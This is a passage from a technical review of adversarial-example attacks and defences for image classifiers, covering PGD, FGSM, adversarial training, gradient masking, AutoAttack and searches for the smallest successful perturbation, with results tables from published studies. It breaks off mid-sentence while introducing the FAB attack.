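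Restarts help when some starting points lead to an error and others don't. On the MNIST contest's leaderboard, accuracy is 92.52% under one run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% after 50 restarts. On a test set of 10,000 digits, that is 290 more errors from the same attack with the same budget. On MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the equivalent contest for CIFAR-10, ten restarts of 20-step PGD lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%. Restarts also add computation. A 100-step attack with 20 restarts needs up to 2,000 gradients for each image, compared with one for FGSM.

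Later researchers automated the choice of step size. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box. At set checkpoints it either keeps the step size or halves it and continues from the best point found so far. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Two versions of Auto-PGD are part of AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses to rank models. That ranking includes 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

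Fixed-step PGD remains common, particularly in training, where every extra step adds time. *SORA* (2026), for instance, trains with either two steps of 4/255 or ten steps of 2/255.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues designed PGD as part of a method for training robust networks. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

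minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer solves the outer minimization, and the attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets. The attacker has the advantage of moving second, with full knowledge of the weights. Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and credit three papers from 2015 with applying them to adversarial examples. Those papers solved the inner problem with a single linear step, much as FGSM does.

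If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in the box, is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no permitted perturbation can change the predicted class. PGD can't prove this, because the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

Adversarial training with PGD takes a batch of training inputs, replaces each with the adversarial example that PGD finds for the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those examples. It then repeats the process with another batch. With k attack steps, training takes about k + 1 times as long as usual, so the 7-step attack makes it about eight times as long. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still formulates the problem this way, with FGSM or PGD approximately solving the inner maximization, which finds the adversarial examples.

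Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem lets the trainer find the worst perturbation first and then compute the gradient for the weights as if that perturbation were fixed. They acknowledged that the conditions don't hold exactly, because common networks have kinks where the slope jumps and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They argued for using the update anyway because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

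Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary of the theorem that Mądry and colleagues had used. It shows that even with an exact worst-case example, the update can increase the worst-case loss, however small the step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this to using a single adversarial example for each input. Suppose two perturbations both give a loss of 1. An update that lowers the loss on one to 0.9 may raise the loss on the other to 1.1, which increases the worst-case loss.

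The counterexample invalidates the general proof but not the practical results. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that accounts for several perturbations, and it improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Standard PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

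### The results of 2018

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. With ordinary training, the same design classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly and 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training it scored as follows, still at ε = 0.3:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
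| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Twenty restarts of the 40-step attack caused more errors than one run of 100 steps. The error rate was 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack, so testing only with FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors that PGD found.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 7-step PGD and a budget of eight of the 255 brightness steps. Its accuracy was 87.3% on the original images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network had reached 100% on its training images against PGD at the same budget, so its lower accuracy on new images was a failure to generalise. They called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Networks have since improved, and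 *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one in RobustBench's March 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking that keeps 66.10% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack.

The choice of attack in training made a larger difference than the choice in testing. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways:

| Training | Original images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
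| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples is almost perfectly accurate under FGSM but gets every image wrong under PGD. It also does better on FGSM images than on the originals, an effect Kurakin and colleagues had named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and its changes are so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly discourage using FGSM for either attack or defence in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

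In the related work section of their 2018 paper, Mądry and colleagues also cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at ε = 0.7. On a 0-to-1 scale, a budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could keep that accuracy against a strong attack, and the reported figure reflects the weakness of FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that one-step training gave little protection against iterative attacks on ImageNet. Their trained Inception v3 classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack at ε = 8 but 3.0% under the iterative version. They also tried training on iterative examples, but it didn't help, which seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result. They suspected that their network was too small, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same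 answer for every image. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* points instead to the lack of a random start. The two groups also used different datasets, and Kurakin and colleagues kept half of each training batch unaltered, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but not its curvature. Madry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They thought these attacks covered most of what a real attacker could do, because nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods. They compared this standard of security to the one in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

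Their main evidence came from restarting PGD many times. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the box until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image clustered closely, without extreme outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different points. These end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation behind FGSM would have predicted a lower loss. The loss had many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so an attacker does about equally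 well by finding any of them.

The networks trained against PGD also resisted other attacks. When PGD maximized a different loss, based on the gap between logits, the MNIST network had 94.0% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network had 46.8%, close to the results with cross-entropy.

This evidence supports the conjecture without proving it, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. If only one start in a million led to such a peak, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time. In a box with many dimensions, even a wide region can occupy a tiny share of the volume. For a sensor window of 1,152 numbers, a region that spans 99% of the box's width along every input fills only about one part in 100,000 of the box's volume.

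All the restarts use the same method, so they can all fail in the same way. If a network's gradients are zero or misleading across most of the box, every run stalls and the final losses cluster just as tightly. Mądry and colleagues suspect this happened when they tested their MNIST network with L2 budgets, where PGD greatly overstated the network's robustness. Ten images from two datasets also can't establish how the loss behaves for other networks or other kinds of data.

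The contest to attack the MNIST network provides a rough check on PGD at the budget the network was trained for. By August 2021, the best attack on the leaderboard had lowered accuracy to 88.00%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts. After four years of attempts, that was about 160 more errors out of 10,000 digits. Some of the entries that beat PGD were also first-order attacks, but they used a different loss or better starting points.

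## Experiments on how far the two attacks can be trusted

After four years, contestants had lowered the MNIST challenge network's accuracy by less than two percentage points more than PGD did. On other networks, PGD has overestimated accuracy by far more. When PGD fails on an input, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the reported accuracy is the same in both cases.

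For very small networks, a solver can find the exact accuracy under attack by covering every permitted perturbation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this in *Fast is better than free* for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts gave accuracies of 97.66% and 97.53%, while the exact figures were 96.7% and 96.8%. PGD therefore overestimated accuracy by less than one percentage point. The solver couldn't finish at ε = 0.3 or on networks for datasets larger than MNIST, so such direct comparisons are rare.

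### How gradients come to mislead an attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack, making the model look more robust than it is. Ordinary floating-point rounding can cause it. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the logit gap (wrong class minus correct class) multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the correct logit is 3 higher, that probability is about 0.047 and PGD works normally. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, but it lowers the probability to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

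*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The model classified 81.30% of the original images correctly and 79.67% under an attack that used cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to 41.16% under an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

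Some defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways this happens and an attack for each:

| Problem | How a defence causes it | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | It includes a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero or undefined | Run the step as usual, but compute the gradient as if it left the input unchanged |
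| Stochastic gradients | It transforms each input at random | Average the gradient over many random transformations |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | It feeds a network's output back into the network many times | Search over other variables that avoid the loop |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, using attacks adapted to get around gradient masking. Of the seven defences that relied on masking, six fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the other kept 55%. PGD training, one of the two that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. A sensor pipeline that rounds readings to the instrument's smallest step would also mask gradients, even if nobody intended it as a defence.

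### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Wong and colleagues named this problem catastrophic overfitting and showed that accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, or passes through the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which the collapse came at about epoch 13 and accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time, so anyone monitoring only FGSM would have seen an improvement.

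This probably happens because FGSM training uses so few of the points in the box. Starting from the original input, FGSM moves each value by the full ε or, where the slope is zero, not at all. The network can learn to be right at those points and wrong between them, like the one-dimensional margin that was positive at 0 and 1 but negative around 0.4. Wong and colleagues found that more of PGD's changes fell between zero and the edge of the box on a collapsed network than on one that had trained successfully. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a similar explanation, that the network learns to defeat FGSM by making its own gradient useless for finding adversarial examples.

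A random start before the FGSM step often prevents the collapse. These CIFAR-10 results are all for ε = 8/255, and the test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Original images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
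| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Accuracy on the original images doesn't reveal the collapse, since one of the collapsed networks has the highest such accuracy in the table. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training, which explains why people keep trying to make FGSM training work.

Randomised FGSM training is an unreliable remedy. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues repeated an earlier version of it with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so the result depended heavily on the seed. Their own version averaged 86.21% and varied by less than a point. Random-start FGSM training also breaks down at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it gave 43.17% robust accuracy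 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.00% at 12/255.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews more than a dozen proposed fixes, which change the step size, the starting point or the loss. *SORA* includes plain FGSM training as a baseline, despite its tendency to collapse, to show how well other methods overcome the problem. Detecting the collapse is much easier than preventing it. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one small batch of training data after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack plunged. With early stopping, the network in the first row of the table kept 38.86% robust accuracy.

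### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated results on PGD's fixed step size, on the cross-entropy loss and on the habit of testing with only one kind of attack. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It halves its step size at a checkpoint if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last one raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
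- Auto-PGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The basic DLR loss is the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same loss, so inflating the logits no longer hides a model's vulnerability.

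Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. For 48 of them, it measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. PGD can be a very good test when it is run with that many steps and restarts.

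The separate results show why the mixture matters. Besides two PGD-trained networks, the table has defences by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their respective colleagues:

| Model | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
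| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Changing the loss and targeting particular classes reduced the apparent accuracy of Pang's model under attack from 89.48% to zero. On Xiao's model, Square Attack, which is a random search, did better than either version of Auto-PGD. That shouldn't happen if the gradients are informative. Square Attack also did better on the PGD-trained MNIST network, though by a much smaller margin. It was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST models, so even PGD training may mask gradients a little on that dataset.

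A proof shows that one of those MNIST models classifies at least 93.32% of the test digits correctly under any perturbation within ε = 0.3. Under AutoAttack, it still classified 93.96% correctly. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so AutoAttack overstated it by at most 0.64 percentage points for this model. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

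### Current results on images

In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, robust models had between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and between 16% and 54% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, the range was 26% to 64%. One of the stronger ImageNet models had 78.80% accuracy on the original images and 62.12% under attack.

The CIFAR-10 range leaves out the best models. *Auto-ART* includes a model by Wang and colleagues that scores 70.69%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by the same group as fifth in the ranking and a larger one by Bartoldson and colleagues as first.

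Figures from weaker attacks don't belong beside these. You and Lee tested the same CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks at 8/255. GAT and TRADES in the table are training methods with modified losses:

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 54.78% | 53.87% | 53.30% | 47.96% |
| TRADES | 54.25% | 53.39% | 52.77% | 50.16% |
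| PGD training | 52.99% | 52.30% | 51.82% | 48.33% |
| FGSM training, random start | 47.28% | 45.60% | 44.66% | 43.34% |

GAT ranks first under every version of PGD but third under AutoAttack. Going from 10 PGD steps to 50 steps with ten restarts lowers its accuracy by only 1.48 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by another 5.34, so more PGD steps and restarts couldn't have corrected the ranking.

Many papers run AutoAttack on only part of a test set to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the RobustBench figures. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish GAT from TRADES.

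AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in a defence that is unusual in a way none of its four parts handles. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto gold standard but proposes a special attack for defences that give the network extra "dummy" classes. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence.

### When PGD goes round in circles

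Fixed-step PGD is deterministic after its starting point. If it reaches the same perturbation twice, it computes the same gradient and takes the same next step, so it repeats the loop until its steps run out. This happened in the one-dimensional example, where δ alternated between 0.25 and 0.5.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of PGD that stores a short code for every perturbation it visits and stops when a code recurs. They compared it with ordinary PGD on twelve RobustBench models, starting from the original image and taking up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Each model had the same accuracy under both versions.

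| Dataset | Models | Steps saved | PGD's distance from the RobustBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% | Within 1 point for all but one model |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% | Within 3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | About 2% for two models, 96% for the other two | Within 7 points |

Successful PGD attacks took a median of two or three steps on all twelve models. Failed attacks often began to cycle within 100 steps, and on some models the median starting point of the cycle was below step 40. On those models, 1,000-step PGD is mostly a short attack followed by hundreds of repeated steps, so a large step count doesn't prove that the test was demanding.

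Once PGD enters a cycle, that run will never succeed, but the input may still be unsafe. In the variant of the one-dimensional example where the model errs only between 0.33 and 0.47, PGD steps over that interval forever. Cycle detection would stop the run sooner but would still lead to the wrong conclusion that the input is safe.

Doldo and colleagues also restarted PGD from a random point whenever it began to cycle, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR models. They argue that PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their numbers for this comparison look doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with 500 steps across five starts. Croce and Hein got 61.74% with a single run of 100 steps. The longer attack should have lowered accuracy at least about as much, so something probably went wrong in the newer Auto-PGD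 run. Doldo and colleagues report 62.02% under their own PGD, which is close to Croce and Hein's figure. Their saving in computing time doesn't depend on this comparison.

### The step at which each input fails

Robust accuracy measures how often inputs survive an attack, but not how the attack unfolds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) examines the whole path of each attack. It compares three copies of a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had PGD training, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2. For each copy, the study recorded one 20-step PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. It measured accuracy separately, with restarts.

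| Training | Original images | PGD at ε = 0.1 | PGD at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Steps-to-failure is the number of the first step at which the prediction becomes wrong. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps scattered throughout the attack, while many images stayed correctly classified through all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. The average loss differed much less clearly between the two robust networks, ending at 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other, even though their accuracies differ by nearly 60 points. The study concludes that steps-to-failure reflects robustness better than the loss does.

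That gap is for ε = 0.2, but the published paths are for ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by 2.28 points, so we would expect similar loss curves. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, about 85% are still classified correctly at ε = 0.1 on one network and 89% on the other, so the two histograms of failure steps should also look fairly similar. The experiment would need the paths at ε = 0.2 to support its main claim, and it covers only one dataset and one small network.

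Recording steps-to-failure is still useful for checking whether an attack ran long enough. If inputs are still failing at steps 18, 19 and 20 of a 20-step attack, the attack was too short. If the last failure came at step 6 of 100, extra steps from the same start probably won't help. Steps-to-failure depends on the step size and is not a distance, so it can't replace a search for the smallest epsilon that makes the model fail.

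### Why FGSM and PGD remain in use

AutoAttack is too slow for adversarial training, which has to attack every batch of data. On an input that resists attack, AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient-based steps and another 5,000 queries, compared with a single 20-step run of PGD.

FGSM and PGD each take only a few lines of code, and new results are easy to compare with years of earlier ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, 20-step PGD and 100-step PGD alongside AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses AutoAttack for its robustness figures but compares training and test data using 10-step PGD, which it calls a "standard and computationally stable choice".

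PGD is also easier than AutoAttack to adapt to a new kind of model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about images. Llama was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it. With PGD alone, it's hard to know whether Llama was more robust or just harder to attack by that method. AutoAttack would need changes for such models, and even for some simple classifiers. Its DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted version also uses the fourth, so neither can run on a detector with only two classes, "fall" and "no fall".

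The case for replacing FGSM and PGD is strongest when a paper claims that a model is robust or ranks one defence above another. GAT's rank in the table depended on the attack, and an FGSM-trained network can look almost perfectly robust when tested with FGSM. A successful attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, so if FGSM lowers accuracy to 5%, a stronger attack could only confirm the result. It therefore makes sense to run PGD first and use the more computationally demanding attacks only on inputs the model still classifies correctly.

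### Checks to apply to any paper

Earlier papers disagreed on whether larger networks are more robust, possibly because some of the attacks had failed. To check for this problem in their own experiments, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested ten sizes of each of three network types with PGD, repeated the tests with AutoAttack, and then ran a software package that looks for six known signs of a failing attack. The package found none of these signs, and the larger networks were more robust under both attacks.

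A reader without the model can check the paper for the following results. Several come from the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, who caution that these signs may not catch every case.

1. **More steps.** Accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows, for example from 20 to 100. If it is still falling at the largest number, the true figure is lower. Iterative attacks should also beat FGSM. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck.
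2. **Restarts.** An input should count as robust only if it survives every start. A drop of a point or so after ten restarts is common. A much larger one means that a single run depends on luck.
3. **A step-size sweep.** Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. A step of ε/4 with momentum was most often the best, but the extreme 2ε worked best on some models that masked their gradients. One untested step size is a weak basis for a claim of robustness.
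4. **A very large epsilon.** Accuracy should fall to zero. On inputs scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 1 lets the attacker replace any input with any other, so a model that still scores 30% has exposed a broken attack. Z-scored sensor data has no such natural end point, and the authors should keep raising ε until accuracy reaches zero.
5. **A gradient-free comparison.** Square Attack, or adversarial examples made on a different model, should do no better than PGD. *Auto-ART* automates this check and uses a gap of 0.15 between the two kinds of attack as its threshold. Trying random points in the box is easier but much weaker: if 100,000 of them turn up an error that PGD missed, PGD has failed, while finding nothing is little reassurance.

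## Measuring the smallest successful epsilon for each input

Each robust accuracy so far applies to a single budget. If a model has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, attacks on all its inputs could start to succeed just below that budget or at a hundredth of it. The alternative is to measure the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each input. This doesn't require choosing ε in advance, which helps with sensor data, where no standard value exists.

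### Three quantities

"The smallest epsilon" can mean three different things:

- The true smallest adversarial change is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction, whether or not anyone has found it. It depends only on the model and the input.
- The minimal successful epsilon is the smallest budget at which a named attack changes the prediction. The attack has produced a perturbation that works, so the true smallest change can't be larger.
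- A verifier's lower bound is the largest budget at which a program has proved that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. The critical epsilon is the largest budget for which this is true, proved or not, so it can't be smaller than the verifier's bound.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that the critical epsilon and the true smallest change are in theory almost the same number. An attack approaches that number from above and a verifier from below.

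For a linear model, all three coincide. In the three-weight model used earlier to derive FGSM (weights 2, −1 and 0.5), dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights gave 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The inputs move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count such a tie as a success and also give the rule for other norms. For L2, the divisor is the square root of the sum of squared weights, so the smallest successful epsilon is 0.7 / √5.25, or about 0.31. The formula holds only while every input stays inside its valid range. If one input reached the end of its range early, the others would have to move further.

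Deep networks have no such formula, and an attack can find a distance well above the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this gap in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using an MNIST network with only 24 neurons in each layer, small enough for a verifier called Reluplex to analyze. They took ten digits and aimed each at the nine wrong classes. For each of the 90 cases, they compared the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, described below, with the true minimum, which they computed to within 0.001.

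| Network | Cases the verifier finished | Attack's average distance | True average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| PGD training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The true minimum was about 12% smaller on average, but 30% or 40% smaller in many cases. In the worst cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one. Starting with a small step towards the true solution helped, but an attacker doesn't know where that is, and random starting steps didn't help much. The average gap may also be larger than 12% on the cases the verifier couldn't finish. For the ordinary network, the attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the verifier had mostly finished the cases with short distances.

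### Sweeping a grid of budgets

The simplest search runs the attack at each budget in a list, such as 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.30, and records the smallest one that works. Its resolution is the spacing between budgets. With 40-step PGD, 30 budgets need up to 1,200 gradients per input, not counting restarts. A search that starts at the smallest budget can stop at its first success, so the most robust inputs take the most computation.

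FGSM needs a fine grid because it can succeed at one ε and fail at a larger one. In the overshoot example, where it works only for ε between about 0.176 and 0.624, an upward sweep in steps of 0.1 finds a success at 0.2. A search that starts at the upper limit, ε = 1, and stops when the attack fails there would wrongly record the input as surviving every budget. A coarse sweep can produce the same error. In the variant where the model is wrong only between 0.33 and 0.47, a grid of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 skips the whole region.

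Carlini and Wagner ran such a sweep with FGSM, aiming each image at a randomly chosen wrong class. FGSM failed at every ε on 58% of the MNIST images and 49% of the CIFAR-10 images. The iterative version succeeded on every image in both datasets, so the FGSM failures came from the attack, not the model.

Two record-keeping habits prevent some of these errors. The first is to count an input that breaks at 0.2 as broken at 0.3, even if the attack fails when run at 0.3, because every larger budget also permits a perturbation of size 0.2. The second is to record the size of the perturbation found instead of the attack's budget. If an attack with a budget of 0.10 returns a perturbation whose largest entry is 0.07, then 0.07 is the better value to record.

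### Binary search around PGD

A binary search reaches a fine resolution in far fewer runs. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, used one to turn PGD and other fixed-budget attacks into searches for the smallest change. They start at ε = 1/255 and double ε after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that fails and a larger one that works. They then test the midpoint, keep the half that still contains the switch from failure to success, and repeat. Suppose PGD breaks an input at every budget from 12.6/255 upwards:

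| Run | ε tested, in units of 1/255 | Result | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | All fail | Above 8 |
| 5 | 16 | Succeeds | 8 to 16 |
| 6 | 12 | Fails | 12 to 16 |
| 7 | 14 | Succeeds | 12 to 14 |
| 8 | 13 | Succeeds | 12 to 13 |
| 9 | 12.5 | Fails | 12.5 to 13 |
| 10 | 12.75 | Succeeds | 12.5 to 12.75 |

After ten runs, the smallest successful epsilon is 12.75/255, or 0.05, with an uncertainty of 0.25/255. Sweeping upward in steps of 0.25/255 would take 51 runs. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per input, which leaves about 100 PGD steps for each of the ten runs.

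The search relies on an attack that works at one budget also working at every larger budget. This is much closer to true for PGD than for FGSM, but PGD's random start can still cause exceptions. If run 8 had failed because of an unlucky start, the search would have moved up to between 13 and 14 and ended at 13.25/255, because it never returns to a half it has discarded. Restarts at each budget make such errors rarer but increase computation proportionately.

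### Rescaling the step size

If a search changes only ε and keeps the step size α fixed, the quality of the PGD attack varies with the budget. For example, 40 steps of α = 0.00125 suit ε = 0.02, but they can move each input value by at most 0.05. An attack that starts from the original input therefore does exactly the same thing at budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and an input that needs a change of 0.08 appears to survive the whole search. When the step is too large, such as α = 0.01 with ε = 0.005, the first step overshoots the box of allowed changes and clipping returns every value to an edge, so PGD can only jump from corner to corner.

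Making α a fixed fraction of ε fixes this. Mądry and colleagues' rule sets the total movement across all steps to 2.5ε. For 40 steps, that gives α = ε/16, which is 0.00125 at ε = 0.02 and 0.01875 at ε = 0.30.

Carlini and Wagner kept α at 1/256 while they searched over ε for the iterative attack. When they counted only the easiest wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image, the average smallest budget was 0.0078, which is two such steps. At that budget, a pixel can take only five values, so the attack might well have found smaller changes with a finer step.

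### Attacks that minimise the change directly

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, with no budget set in advance. One run gives a distance for each input, and an analyst can use those distances to calculate the accuracy at any ε.

**DeepFool** treats the network as linear at the current point, finds the nearest class boundary and steps towards it. It repeats this until the prediction changes. It is fast, but Croce and Hein explain that it tends to move further than necessary because nothing in it favours points near the original input.

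The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant, c, times a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the wrong answer. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds. If c is too large, the penalty outweighs the size of the change, and the change ends up larger than necessary, so the attack also has to search for a suitable c. The L-infinity norm counts only the largest entry of the perturbation, so gradient descent reduces that entry while another grows to replace it. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry that exceeds a cap, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time all the entries fit under it. They report that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

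**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is Croce and Hein's correction of DeepFool. At each step it does the following:

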